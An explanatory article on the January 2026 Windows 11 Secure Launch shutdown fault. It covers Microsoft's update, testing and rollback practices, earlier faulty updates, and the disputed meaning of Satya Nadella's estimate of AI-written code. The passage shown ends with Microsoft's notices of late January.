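# The Windows 11 shutdown fault of January 2026 and the dispute over AI-written code

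## How Windows updates are made and repaired, and how they failed before 2026

On 13 January 2026 Microsoft released a Windows security update. After installing it, some PCs restarted when users told them to shut down or hibernate. Microsoft dates the full repair to 10 February. Commentators blamed AI because Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said in April 2025 that AI wrote perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories, and Fortune's *Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on rise* (2025) had reported a share of up to 30 percent in some projects. To judge that explanation, readers need to know how Microsoft builds, tests and repairs Windows updates, and how those updates failed before AI tools could write code.

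### The monthly cycle

Microsoft has released Windows security fixes monthly since 2003, according to its *Reflecting on 20 years of Windows Patch Tuesday* (2023). They come out on the second Tuesday of the month, which administrators call Patch Tuesday, usually at 10 a.m. Pacific time. Microsoft said in a December 2018 blog post that it chose this slot to give businesses plenty of time to test and install the updates.

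The update released that day is cumulative, meaning that one package contains the month's new fixes and every earlier fix for that version of Windows. A PC that has missed three months catches up by installing only the latest package. Microsoft identifies each package by a "KB" number, short for Knowledge Base, its collection of support articles. In *Release cycle*, a reference page for administrators, Microsoft explains that it bundles fixes because if every PC had a different subset, Windows would split into many slightly different systems, some of them unreliable or insecure.

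On the fourth Tuesday of the month, Microsoft offers an optional preview update for the newest releases of Windows only. By Microsoft's count, these included versions 26H1, 25H2 and 24H2 in July 2026 (the number is the year, and H1 or H2 the half). The update has no new security fixes, but it contains other changes that Microsoft plans to include in the next Patch Tuesday package, so that administrators can try them on a few machines first.

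Microsoft releases an out-of-band update outside this schedule when a fault or security hole is too urgent to leave until the next month. Between 2008 and 2012, the company used such updates against threats like the Conficker worm, a program that spread by itself from PC to PC. Out-of-band updates also fix problems caused by earlier updates. They are cumulative too, so an administrator who has not installed a faulty Patch Tuesday package can skip it and install the corrected one instead.

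Windows Update, a service built into every copy of Windows, finds, downloads and installs packages with little or no help from the user. Administrators can also look up a package by its KB number on the Microsoft Update Catalog website, download it, and install it by hand or with their company's management tools. Microsoft releases monthly security updates through both, but it puts out-of-band updates that it classes as noncritical only in the Catalog. An ordinary PC, which checks only Windows Update, can therefore keep a fault for days after Microsoft has released a repair.

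Each month Microsoft also has to produce many of its fixes for several versions of Windows. It supports each yearly release of Windows 11 for 24 months in the Home and Pro editions and 36 months in the Enterprise and Education editions, so several releases are always in service together. For version 23H2, Microsoft set the end of updates at 11 November 2025 for home users and 10 November 2026 for businesses. It also has to produce fixes for Windows 10, the long-term editions and the server versions. In 2018 the monthly updates reached more than a billion devices, the oldest of which still ran Windows XP under special support contracts.

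When these versions share a component with a security flaw, Microsoft has to fix the flaw in all of them. The surrounding code differs between versions, so engineers have to adapt the fix to each one and test it there. Programmers call this backporting. It is one reason an update can break something in an older release but not in the newest, or the reverse.

### The choice that a faulty update forces

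A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that worked before. If a PC shut down properly on Monday but doesn't on Wednesday, after an update on Tuesday, the update probably caused a regression. The term applies regardless of who wrote the change, how they wrote it, or which tools they used.

Because a cumulative update is a single package, users cannot keep the good fixes and refuse the bad one. According to Microsoft's reference page *Known Issue Rollback*, this used to leave users with two options. They could uninstall or skip the whole update and go without that month's security fixes, or they could install it and live with the fault until it was repaired. Waiting for the next month's package does not help unless Microsoft has repaired the faulty change by then, because that package contains it too. The choice can be unpleasant for a company with thousands of PCs,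 since most organisations treat the monthly security updates as mandatory.

Known Issue Rollback lets Microsoft undo some faulty changes without removing the rest of an update. When programmers fix an ordinary bug, they leave the old code in place and add the new code beside it, as Vernon explained in *Known Issue Rollback* (2021), a post on Microsoft's blog for administrators. Each time Windows reaches that point, it checks a setting that determines which version runs. The default is the new one. If the new code causes harm, Microsoft changes the setting from its own servers, and the PC returns to the old code after its next restart. This brings back the original bug, which is presumably milder. Businesses that manage their own updates have to apply the change themselves, using a policy file that Microsoft publishes.

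Vernon gave the example of the April 2020 preview update for Windows 10, version 1903, which contained a faulty fix for the Microsoft Store. For players who had bought add-ons for a game, Windows no longer recognised the licence, and the game would not run. On 27 April, when about 110,000 PCs had the update, Microsoft's staff noticed around a dozen posts on Twitter, Reddit and similar sites that described the same symptom and hinted that a Windows update was the cause. They had found the faulty change by 29 April and decided that evening to switch it off. Within a day 145 million PCs had received the setting that disabled it, and by 3 May 236 million had. Only about 170,000 PCs had installed the update by the time engineers traced the fault, so the rollback was a precaution for nearly all the PCs that received the setting.

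By March 2021, about 80 percent of the fixes for recent versions of Windows 10 came with such a switch. Security fixes do not have one, because anyone who could change the setting could bring back the vulnerability. So when a security fix causes the regression, Microsoft has to write and release new code, and until it does, users have only the old options.

### Who tests Windows

For many years Microsoft employed dedicated testers alongside its programmers. Many were "software development engineers in test", programmers who wrote automated tests and the systems to run them, and who also checked new features by hand. Gergely recalled in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* that teams across the company commonly had two developers for each tester until about 2014. His own team at Skype, which Microsoft owned, had twelve developers and six testers in 2012. Microsoft had already made smaller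 cuts to its testing staff. BetaNews' *Microsoft Lays Off 62 Windows Testers* (2005) reported that the company dismissed 62 Windows testers in January 2005 and gave automation as the reason.

The large change came in July 2014, a few months after Nadella became chief executive. He told Bloomberg that with newer methods of building cloud software, it often made sense for developers to test their own work, without a separate team (Bass, *Microsoft to Announce Job Cuts as Soon as This Week*, 2014). On 17 July Microsoft announced that it would cut 18,000 jobs, roughly 14 percent of its workforce (Kell, *Microsoft to slash 18,000 jobs over the next year*, 2014). Of these, 12,500 were in the phone business it had bought from Nokia, and the other 5,500 were in the rest of the company.

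It is unclear how many of the 5,500 tested Windows. Mary Jo Foley of ZDNet wrote that the Windows group would no longer need a number of its engineers, "primarily dedicated testers", in a report that survives as MacSurfer's *Beyond 12,500 former Nokia employees, who else is Microsoft laying off?*. People close to the company had told her it might be a "good chunk" of them, but she had no figure. Terry Myerson, who ran the group, told his staff in a memo that he was "changing the ratio of people working across disciplines", which is consistent with Foley's account but does not confirm it. Softpedia published the memo in *Terry Myerson, head of the OS group, sent a letter* (2014). The Seattle Times reported that commenters on an anonymous blog popular with employees also named Windows testers among the hardest hit, but Microsoft did not say where it made the cuts.

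Microsoft has since confirmed the change of method, but not the number of people. *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) says that with Windows 10 the company shifted "base functional testing" to the development teams, so the programmers who write a feature also check that it works. Other teams still examined the system as a whole. Microsoft now relied more on volunteers in its Windows Insider program, who run unfinished versions on their own PCs, and on telemetry, the diagnostic data that PCs send back automatically. Its own Windows staff also used the latest internal builds for their daily work. Microsoft made the change partly because it counted 16 million different combinations of hardware and driver software on Windows 10 PCs, far more than any laboratory could hold.

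Microsoft described how it tests the monthly updates in the post of December 2018. Engineers test the area of code that a fix has changed, partly by hand. Laboratories inside and outside Microsoft then run a broad set of tests on tens of thousands of different devices to look for regressions elsewhere. Insiders receive the non-security fixes early, but not the coming month's security fixes, because attackers could analyse the unreleased code and find the vulnerability before anyone had patched it. A small, closed group of large customers and software makers tests those fixes instead. Security fixes therefore have the fewest outside testers before release, and Microsoft cannot simply switch them off afterwards.

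Jerry Berg, a former senior tester with 15 years at Microsoft, argued in 2019 that the loss of testers had made Windows updates worse. gHacks summarised his argument in *Former Microsoft Employee explains why bugs in Windows updates increased*. Berg said the old team ran its tests on real PCs with many different processors, sound cards and drives. Microsoft then moved most testing to virtual machines, which are simulated computers without that variety, so testing missed faults that depend on particular hardware. In his view, telemetry would not make up for this because it registers crashes but often misses a feature that malfunctions without crashing, and volunteers' reports tend to lack the details engineers need.

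This mechanism is plausible, since computer faults are hard to describe in detail. But Berg left after Windows 8.1 shipped, so his account of later testing is second-hand. The gHacks article's claim that Microsoft dismissed almost the whole Windows test team goes well beyond what Foley could establish, and Microsoft's 2018 description of its testing includes many physical devices.

Few figures could settle whether Windows updates became less reliable. Microsoft said in 2018 that calls and chats to customer service had fallen steadily for three years while the number of Windows 10 PCs grew, but how often people ask for help is only loosely related to how often updates fail. In an October 2018 Ars Technica article, reproduced by MacSurfer, Peter Bright reported a widespread belief that the monthly updates had become worse with Windows 10, but acknowledged that data was "notably lacking".

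Some evidence from elsewhere in Microsoft points the other way. The team behind Visual Studio Team Services, an online service for programmers, merged its developers and testers and replaced its slow old tests with smaller, faster ones. In 2017 its head, Brian Harry, reported better quality as a result. Gergely, who quotes him, approves of the change in general but adds that Windows needs a different approach to quality than an online service does. Microsoft cut Windows testers and changed how it tests, but the claim that this raised the number of faulty updates is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

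### Faults from before the AI tools

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programmers, became generally available in June 2022, after a limited preview that began in June 2021. The faults of 2018, 2020 and January 2022 all came before such tools were in wide use. Those of 2018 and 2020 are clearer examples of failure without AI because they also came before the preview.

The worst of the faulty updates before 2026 was the October 2018 Update for Windows 10, which deleted people's files. Microsoft released it on 2 October 2018 (*Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763*, 2018). It was a feature update, a large update that adds functions and changes the version number, and at first only people who checked for it received it. Microsoft stopped the release two days later because some users could no longer find their documents and pictures.

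Microsoft explained the cause of the file loss in *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018). Windows lets users redirect a standard folder such as Documents to another place, for example from a full C drive to a new D drive. After the previous feature update, people who had done this complained that an extra, empty Documents folder had appeared, so Microsoft added code to remove the empty duplicates. Combined with another change to the update process, that code also removed the original folders, and users who had redirected a folder without moving their old files lost them.

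Microsoft said it had reports of actual data loss from 0.01 percent of installations. It gave Insiders a corrected version on 9 October and released the update again on 13 November, six weeks after the first attempt. The case is awkward for the new way of testing because Insiders had reported the deletions before the first release, as bit-tech noted in *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims*. Their reports seem to have been overlooked among many others. Microsoft responded by letting Insiders mark how severe a problem was, so that a rare but serious fault would stand out.

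The events of February 2020 looked even more like those of 2026. From about 6 February, Windows 7 users who tried to shut down their PCs got a message that they did not have permission to do so. Early suspects included a Microsoft update from mid-January and a version of Bitdefender antivirus. But BornCity, in *Shutdown blockade also affects Windows 10* (2020), noted that Microsoft had released no Windows updates in the days when the trouble began, and that many of the affected PCs had Adobe's Creative Cloud software. Disabling an Adobe service that checks for genuine licences fixed the fault. On 13 February a Microsoft employee confirmed that a recent update to that service was responsible and that Adobe had withdrawn it. Adobe also names its software as the cause in *Fix "You don't have permission to shut down this computer"*.

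Another company's program, not a Windows update, caused the shutdown failures of 2020. Within days, several people had blamed the wrong culprit because of the symptom and its coincidental timing. Their mistake is a useful warning for later disputes. Complaints about shutting down have continued since. In August 2025, JGK asked about the problem on Microsoft's support forum, in *Why does Windows "Update and Shut Down" not work after an update* (2025), and mentioned similar questions going back to 2018. Such posts make it likely that the trouble was real, but they don't show how common it was or what caused it.

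Microsoft's own updates caused faults in January 2022 that particularly affected businesses. After the Patch Tuesday updates of 11 January, some virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that employees use to reach a company's network from outside, stopped working. The fault affected certain standard connection types, including those with a "Vendor ID", which identifies the maker of the equipment. Domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and permissions for a whole organisation, restarted without warning when a Windows security process failed. Microsoft described both faults in its notes on the Windows Server 2022 update, *January 11, 2022—KB5009555 (OS Build 20348.469)* (2022), and added that restarts were more likely on servers with certain arrangements for administrators' accounts.

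On some older systems, Hyper-V, the Windows component that runs virtual machines, could no longer start them. Wccftech, in *Microsoft Releases Emergency Fix for Bugs Brought By Patch Tuesday* (2022), quoted Microsoft's notice about package KB5009624, and My TechDecisions listed Windows 8.1 among the affected systems. One would expect this pattern if a fix had gone wrong in only some versions of Windows, but the notices describe the circumstances of the failures more than the mistakes in the code.

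Microsoft released out-of-band updates on 17 January 2022, six days after the originals. The one for Windows Server 2022, *January 17, 2022—KB5010796 (OS Build 20348.473) Out-of-band* (2022), repaired both the VPN connections and the domain controllers. Every package was in the Update Catalog, but only some also came through Windows Update. During those six days, administrators whose domain controllers kept restarting could remove the January update, but they would lose that month's security fixes.

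### Two faults from 2025

Microsoft's public release health pages list known and resolved faults for each version of Windows. The list for version 23H2 includes two from the year before the shutdown fault. Both came after AI coding tools had spread and after Nadella's remark of April 2025, so neither shows how Windows fared without those tools.

The update of 12 August 2025 broke several Windows recovery functions. "Reset my PC", which reinstalls Windows, could fail, as could repairs through Windows Update and the command that lets administrators wipe a PC remotely. The fault affected versions 23H2 and 22H2 of Windows 11 and several editions of Windows 10, but not servers or Windows 11 version 24H2, the newest release at the time. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 18 August and released an out-of-band repair on 19 August. Microsoft did not give a cause in its entry on the fault, so outsiders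 cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code.

The cause of the October 2025 failures is public because Microsoft had intended the change. Windows has an older and a newer software layer for handling the keys on a smart card, the chip card that many employees use to sign in. To close a security hole, the update of 14 October required RSA certificates, a common type on smart cards, to use the newer layer. Programs that still relied on the older layer then failed. Some no longer recognised the card, and others could not sign documents. Microsoft wrote that these operations might "intentionally fail". It had added an advance warning to the Windows system log, but administrators would have had to look for it.

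Microsoft marked the problem as resolved on 22 October, but a permanent repair required the makers of the affected programs to adapt them to the new rule. Until they did, administrators could turn the rule off by changing an entry in the registry, the Windows database of settings. Microsoft planned to remove that option in April 2026. To users who could not sign in on 15 October, this was a regression like any other, but the code worked as its engineers had designed it, so writing it more carefully would not have prevented the older programs from failing.

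The August update had a smaller problem of the same kind. A security fix made Windows ask for an administrator's password whenever a program repaired its own installation, so ordinary users of AutoCAD, a design program, began seeing the prompt. Microsoft narrowed the rule in September and again in late October.

A yearly count of Microsoft's emergency repairs would help in comparing the periods before and after AI tools arrived, but the company's *Release cycle* page gives no yearly total of out-of-band updates. A count from its update histories would need careful rules. The repair of January 2022, for example, was a single event with separate packages for different versions of Windows. The smart-card failures and the 2020 problem with game licences produced no emergency packages, because Microsoft could switch the faulty change off. Known Issue Rollback, in use since late 2019, could therefore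 have reduced the number of out-of-band updates even if Microsoft was making as many mistakes as before. Urgent security fixes would raise the count even in a year when nothing had gone wrong with the updates themselves.

Repair times are easier to compare, and they vary widely. The recovery fault of August 2025 lasted a week. An August 2024 fault that could stop Linux from starting on PCs with both Linux and Windows installed stayed on the same list for nine months, until 13 May 2025.

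## What Microsoft has said about how much of its code AI writes

Most people who blamed AI for the January 2026 faults relied on one sentence that Nadella said on 29 April 2025 at LlamaCon, Meta's conference for programmers who use its Llama language models. In the closing session, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked him how much of Microsoft's code was AI-generated.

Nadella first talked about code review, in which someone checks a change before it joins the product. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft CEO*, he said that use of Microsoft's reviewing agents (AI programs that work through a task in several steps on their own) had increased. He then gave the estimate of 20 to 30 percent as an impression in conversation rather than a measurement, hedging it with "I'd say", "maybe" and "probably".

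GeekWire (2025) reported that Nadella asked Zuckerberg the same question. Zuckerberg had no comparable number for Meta, but he said AI might do half of the development work on Llama within a year.

### "In" or "and"

Nadella estimated the share of "the code that is inside of our repos today" (a repo, or repository, stores a project's code and the history of its changes) and finished with "are probably all written by software". All the published versions of his sentence are nearly identical except for the few words between those two phrases.

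PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI generates 'fantastic' Python code* quotes Nadella as saying "in some of our projects". Going by that wording, the figure of 20 to 30 percent of code applies only to certain projects, and Nadella gave no figure for the rest of the company.

GeekWire, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code* and ITPro's *‘Developers will need to adapt’* quote the phrase as "and some of our projects". With this wording the claim is much larger, because the estimate covers the repositories in general. It can also be heard as two statements, one about the repositories and another that some projects "are probably all written by software". Tom's Hardware took it that way and said in its headline that AI may have written all the code of some projects. TweakTown has a third version, "and in some of our projects", which also extends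 the estimate beyond those projects.

Marquette University's archive of Zuckerberg's public appearances lists a recording of the whole session as Zuckerberg and Nadella's *Welcome to LlamaCon 2025* (2025), and a short clip with a transcript accompanies The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025). The transcript has "in", but it looks machine-made (it spells Llama as "Lama"). In quick speech, an unstressed "and" sounds very much like "in", so either software or a reporter could mishear it. The transcript slightly supports the narrower claim but doesn't settle the matter.

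On any of these readings, AI had by Nadella's estimate written a fifth or more of the code in some Microsoft projects by April 2025. Even if he meant 20 to 30 percent of the code across all the repositories, at least some projects must have had that much. Any broader claim depends on a word that listeners heard differently.

### New code or all code

Taken literally, "the code that is inside of our repos today" means everything in the repositories, including code written long before AI tools. SiliconANGLE read it that way in *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft's code* (2025), giving the figure as up to 30 percent of all the code. TweakTown reported the same remark as 30 percent of the company's new code, which is a very different claim.

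Suppose programmers add 10,000 lines of code in a month to a repository of 1,000,000 lines. AI drafts 3,000 of the new lines, and people rewrite 1,000 of those before merging the new code into the shared version of the project.

| What one counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI's drafts, as a share of the new code | 3,000 ÷ 10,000 | 30% |
| AI's drafts, as a share of the whole repository | 3,000 ÷ 1,010,000 | about 0.3% |
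| Drafted lines that nobody rewrote, as a share of the new code | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 | 20% |
| Drafted lines that nobody rewrote, as a share of the whole repository | 2,000 ÷ 1,010,000 | about 0.2% |

The same month's work yields 30 percent or 0.2 percent, and each number is correct for what it counts.

AI's share of the whole repository also rises slowly. If the repository keeps growing by 10,000 lines a month, nobody deletes anything and AI always drafts 30 percent of the additions, that share reaches about 7.6 percent after 34 months, roughly the time between Copilot's general release in June 2022 and Nadella's remark. Reaching 20 percent would take 200 months, or nearly 17 years. The growth rate is made up, and AI could easily have drafted most of the code in a project started in 2024. But in a large, old codebase such as Windows, an AI share of 20 to 30 percent would have been close to impossible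 by April 2025.

Other parts of the conversation also indicate that Nadella probably meant new code, although that isn't quite what he said. PC Gamer reported him as saying that AI was writing new code rather than overhauling existing code, and Techzine's *AI writes 30-40% of Microsoft code* reported that most of the AI-written code was for new projects.

Reports of Google's figures showed the same confusion. Tom's Hardware reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had put AI's share at 25 percent of new code in 2024. ITPro described this as 25 percent of the company's internal source code.

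### What counts as written by AI

AI-written code can mean anything from the end of a line to a complete program. With autocomplete, the tool suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer chooses whether to accept them. With an agent, the programmer describes a fault to fix or a feature to add. The agent then finds and edits the relevant files, may run the tests, and submits the whole change for review. A simple count of lines doesn't distinguish between the two, although the programmer decides far more with autocomplete than with an agent.

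Nadella did not say whether his figure included autocomplete. Techzine objected that if autocomplete counts, AI has been writing much of the world's email for years, and reported that Zuckerberg had raised the same difficulty when he declined to give a percentage for Meta. Computer Weekly's *It's the end of coding as we know it* restated Nadella's remark as a claim that "an AI agent" wrote up to 30 percent of the code, which is stronger than anything in the quoted sentence.

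Agents probably wrote the smaller part of the 20 to 30 percent of Microsoft's code attributed to AI in April 2025. *Microsoft CEO says AI now writes up to 30% of company code* (Buntz, 2025) mentions Microsoft research in which the best agents solved fewer than half of the debugging tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real software faults. Agents have improved greatly since, but Microsoft is unlikely to have let agents that failed that often write a quarter of its code unaided. Much of the AI-written code more likely came from suggestions that programmers accepted, though Microsoft has not confirmed this.

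Buntz cites February 2023 data from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes Copilot, in which programmers accepted Copilot's suggestions for 46 percent of their lines, and for 61 percent in Java. That is well above Nadella's estimate of two years later, when the tools were better. The gap may reflect differences in method rather than less use of AI at Microsoft. GitHub's data covered only people who used Copilot, while Nadella was talking about a company's repositories, to which people also contribute without AI. GitHub also counted suggestions when programmers accepted them, even if the programmers later changed or deleted them.

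Techzine also reported that Nadella mentioned "30-40 percent", and used that range in its headline, but none of the quoted versions of the sentence contains it. He may have been talking about something else, such as how often programmers accept an AI tool's suggestions. A programmer who accepts four out of ten suggestions has an acceptance rate of 40 percent, but those four may make up only a small part of the day's code.

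The word "software" is also ambiguous, because programmers have long used ordinary programs to generate repetitive code, such as the code that lays out an application's windows and buttons. Nadella presumably meant AI, since Zuckerberg had asked about AI, but nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its count, if there was one, separated AI-written code from code generated by ordinary programs. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that neither Microsoft nor Google had explained how it measured its figure, and treated both companies' numbers as rough guidelines at best.

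Nadella also did not say which products he meant. Microsoft's repositories hold code for Windows, Office, the Azure cloud service and Xbox, as well as tests, internal tools and experiments that customers never run. If AI drafted a quarter of all that code, Windows could contain almost none of it or a great deal.

### Python and C++

Nadella's comments on programming languages are the closest the conversation comes to evidence about Windows. PC Gamer reported that he called the AI-generated Python code he had seen "fantastic" but said that C++ still had some way to go. Sharma (2025), in *5 Insights by Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg*, adds that Nadella also rated the results in C# highly and thought those in C++ were improving. Techzine instead understood him to say that Microsoft's existing C++ code was of lower quality than its newer Python code, but the other accounts agree that he was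 comparing what AI produced in each language.

Python is popular for data analysis, AI research and small tools. C and C++ are the main languages of operating systems, including the core of Windows. Tom's Hardware gave several reasons why Python would be easier for AI to write, including its simpler syntax and its handling of memory. A Python program automatically frees memory it no longer needs. In C++ the programmer has to arrange this, and a mistake can crash the program or open a security hole. The effects sometimes appear long after the faulty line has run, so incorrect C++ code can look right and pass a quick test.

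Nadella's remark supports two opposite conclusions and gives no way to weigh them. If Microsoft's engineers knew that AI was weaker in C++, they probably used it less in Windows than elsewhere, so the share of AI-written code there was probably below the general figure. But where they did use it, the code needed more careful checking than Python would have. Tom's Hardware assumed that readers would not want AI "to be writing the next major Windows update", but offered no evidence that it was.

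### Forecasts for 2030

Earlier in 2025, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had said on a podcast that AI could generate 95 percent of code by 2030. Accounts differ on whose code he meant. SiliconANGLE and ITPro thought he meant all code, while PC Gamer thought he meant Microsoft's. According to Buntz, Scott expected people to keep deciding what a program should do and how its parts fit together, and thought AI would move engineers up to that work instead of replacing them. His forecast doesn't show how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing at the time.

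The arithmetic in the example also applies to Scott's figure. AI could draft 95 percent of new code by 2030 if habits changed fast enough, but it could have written 95 percent of all existing code only if someone replaced nearly everything people had written before.

In December 2025 Galen Hunt, one of Microsoft's most senior engineers, seemed to propose just that in a job advertisement on LinkedIn. He wrote that his goal was to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030". His team would combine AI with conventional algorithms to translate the company's largest bodies of code into other languages. He named Rust, a newer language whose compiler (the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) rejects many of the memory mistakes that C and C++ allow. The team's target was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". At that rate, one person could replace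 the whole repository in the example in a month, and AI's share of the code would rise from almost none to almost all, even if the program still did exactly the same thing.

Many readers concluded that Microsoft was about to have AI rewrite Windows. Hunt then updated the post to say that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust with AI. He described his team's work as a research project to make it possible to move code from one language to another, and said he had been looking for engineers to join it, not announcing a strategy for Windows 11 or its successors.

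In his clarification, Hunt ruled out a wholesale rewrite of Windows, but he did not say that Windows engineers worked without AI. A programmer could use Copilot to fix a fault in old C++ code without rewriting Windows. Still, Hunt's goal for 2030 is not evidence of how Microsoft wrote the code it released about three weeks after his post.

### After the 2025 figure

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, had told employees that AI was generating 35 percent of the code for new products. This figure is easier to interpret than Nadella's remark because it covers only new products, which have little or no old code to dilute the share. It is little help in judging Windows, where most of the code is old.

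Journalists were still using the April figure at the time of the shutdown fault. In late January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited Nadella's "about 30%" as an example of the lower shares that other software companies reported, in an article on AI writing all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers. The estimate was nine months old by then, and the article omitted Nadella's "maybe", his range and the qualifier "some of our projects".

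Microsoft's staff have since made broader and less exact claims. A Microsoft engineer said in September 2026 that "typing code is absolutely over" (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing code is absolutely over'*). In November Nadella said that the IDE, the program in which developers traditionally write and test their code, had faded within six months of the arrival of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* that Claude Code had caught Microsoft off guard. Microsoft makes VS Code, one of the most popular code editors, and is now turning it into a hub for AI agents (Abhijith M B, 2026, *The thing that hit us*).

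AI's share of Microsoft's new code very likely rose far above 30 percent by the end of 2026. But Microsoft does not seem to have published a newer company-wide percentage, and remarks about how programmers work are not a substitute for one. Nadella believed in April 2025 that the share was 20 to 30 percent. That estimate is out of date now, and it was already becoming outdated when engineers prepared the updates of January 2026.

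Microsoft seems never to have given a share for Windows itself. The closest it has come is a July 2025 blog post describing how AI checks code, whoever wrote it (Microsoft, 2025). Teams across the company were adapting its AI reviewer to their own needs. Some had it look for regressions by comparing a change with the patterns of past crashes. Others had it confirm that a change sat behind a "gate", a switch like the ones that Known Issue Rollback uses. A count of AI-written lines would not include these reviews, but they could affect how many faults reach users. An AI reviewer may catch a person's mistake, or miss one that a human colleague would have noticed.

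## The shutdown fault, 13 January to 10 February 2026

The fault affected PCs that use, or could use, a Windows security feature called Secure Launch. It protects Windows while the PC starts and sets up protections that stay in force until the PC turns off, so it could plausibly affect shutdown.

### How Secure Launch starts a PC

When a PC turns on, the first program it runs is the firmware, which the manufacturer stores on the motherboard. The firmware starts the programs that load Windows. An attacker who tampers with any of these early programs gains control before Windows' defences are running.

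A PC can detect tampering by measuring each program before it runs. It computes a number from the program's code and stores it in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Changing even one bit of the code changes the number. Someone still has to know which measurements are good, and Microsoft's documentation page *System Guard* explains why this is hard. Thousands of companies sell PCs with many versions of firmware, so a list of good measurements takes a lot of work to maintain. A list of bad ones is easy to evade, because an attacker only has to change one bit.

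Secure Launch, which Microsoft introduced in version 1809 of Windows 10, lets the firmware start the PC without trusting it. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft divides this kind of startup into an untrusted phase and a trusted one. On a PC with an Intel processor, it works roughly like this:

1. The firmware starts the PC and runs the usual Windows loading programs. They copy the files that Windows needs into memory but do not yet start Windows.
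2. The processor takes control of all its cores and forces them onto a single, known path of code. The general name for this technique is "dynamic root of trust for measurement" (DRTM), because trust begins at this moment and not when the power comes on. Intel's version relies on its Trusted Execution Technology (TXT).
3. The TPM records a measurement of the next program, TCB Launch. This program checks the signatures on the files in memory and the firmware's description of the hardware. It also makes sure that the PC will clear its memory after an unexpected reset, so that nobody can restart it and read secrets left behind.
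4. TCB Launch prepares Windows to run and hands control of the protections to the hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. From then on the hypervisor stops attached devices from reading protected memory, and it manages the clearing of memory after a reset.

If unexpected code runs along the trusted path, the TPM records different measurements, and Windows does not get the secrets that the hypervisor protects. The trusted code does not depend on the PC model, so there are only a few good measurements to track.

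Other processors enter the trusted phase differently. AMD's use an instruction called SKINIT, and Qualcomm's, which are ARM64 chips, use a program in a protected area of the chip. Microsoft therefore has to support several versions of the same step, and a mistake in the code for one might not affect the others.

The blog post also suggests how a startup feature could interfere with shutting down. An orderly shutdown presumably has to end the hypervisor's protections in the right order, including the one that responds to an unexpected reset. Secure Launch also restricts System Management Mode, a processor mode in which the manufacturer's code handles power management and other tasks. A mistake in ending the protections or restricting this mode could plausibly make a PC restart instead of turning off. Microsoft has not said that this happened.

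### Secure Boot and Virtual Secure Mode

The fault affected PCs with Secure Launch, though some readers heard that it affected those with Secure Boot, an older and far more common feature. Secure Boot is part of the firmware. From the moment the PC starts, it allows only programs with a trusted signature to run before Windows loads. Secure Launch takes effect later, partway through startup, and establishes trust in the system afresh. A PC can have Secure Boot on and lack the hardware for Secure Launch.

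heise online's *Windows 11 23H2* (2026) named Secure Boot as the feature involved, even within its quotation from Microsoft's notice. The article is an English translation from German, so the two names may have become mixed up on the way. It also pointed out that the January update changed something to do with Secure Boot certificates, but it recognised that this was a separate matter. Anyone who relied on the article would have thought that most modern PCs running version 23H2 were at risk.

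A third feature, Virtual Secure Mode (VSM), became important in the second half of the episode. When VSM is on, the hypervisor sets aside an area of memory that even the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, cannot read. Windows keeps passwords, encryption keys and sign-in tokens there. Petri's *Microsoft Confirms Recent Windows Updates Blocking Shutdown on More PCs* (2026) says VSM builds on Secure Launch, which checks the early startup so that the isolated area has a reliable foundation. A news report reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Microsoft* lists several features that depend on VSM, including Credential Guard, which protects the credentials employees use to sign in to a company's network.

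VSM can run without Secure Launch, so a company can leave Secure Launch off on PCs that support it and still use VSM. Microsoft's later notices referred to "Secure Launch-capable PCs" with VSM enabled, a description that covers these machines.

### Four weeks of repairs

Microsoft released KB5073455, the January cumulative update for version 23H2, on Tuesday 13 January. It acknowledged the fault two days later, at 6:33 p.m. Pacific time on 15 January. According to Microsoft, some PCs with Secure Launch could not shut down or hibernate after the update and restarted instead. (A PC that hibernates saves the contents of its memory to disk and then turns off.)

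Microsoft released the first repair on Saturday 17 January, in an out-of-band update described in *January 17, 2026—KB5077797 (OS Build 22631.6494) Out-of-band* (2026). The update also fixed a fault in remote sign-in. Microsoft offered it only through the Update Catalog, so administrators had to install it themselves.

On 20 January an administrator reported on Microsoft's support forum that PCs with the new package still would not shut down, and others soon reported the same problem. On 23 January Microsoft added to its notice that it was investigating these reports. The company later removed its dated additions when it rewrote the notice, but an early February copy of Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 23H2 known issues and notifications* preserves them.

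On 24 January Microsoft released another out-of-band update, KB5078132, this time through Windows Update, so it could reach many more PCs. It contained the same shutdown repair as the package of 17 January, so it could not help PCs on which that repair had already failed. It also fixed a fault that made programs freeze when saving files to cloud storage. Windows Update offered it only to PCs that had one of the faulty January updates, and installed it automatically only if the user or administrator had chosen to receive new updates as soon as they became available. Everyone else had to select it by hand.

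On 30 January, Microsoft said the failures had continued because the fault also affected Secure Launch-capable PCs with VSM enabled, which it planned to repair in a future update. The next day it added the problem to its support pages for the out-of-band updates, including *January 24, 2026—KB5078132 (OS Build 22631.6495) Out-of-band* (2026). Many PCs must have had both features on, since Secure Launch relies on the hypervisor, and Microsoft did not explain which of these PCs the January repair had helped.

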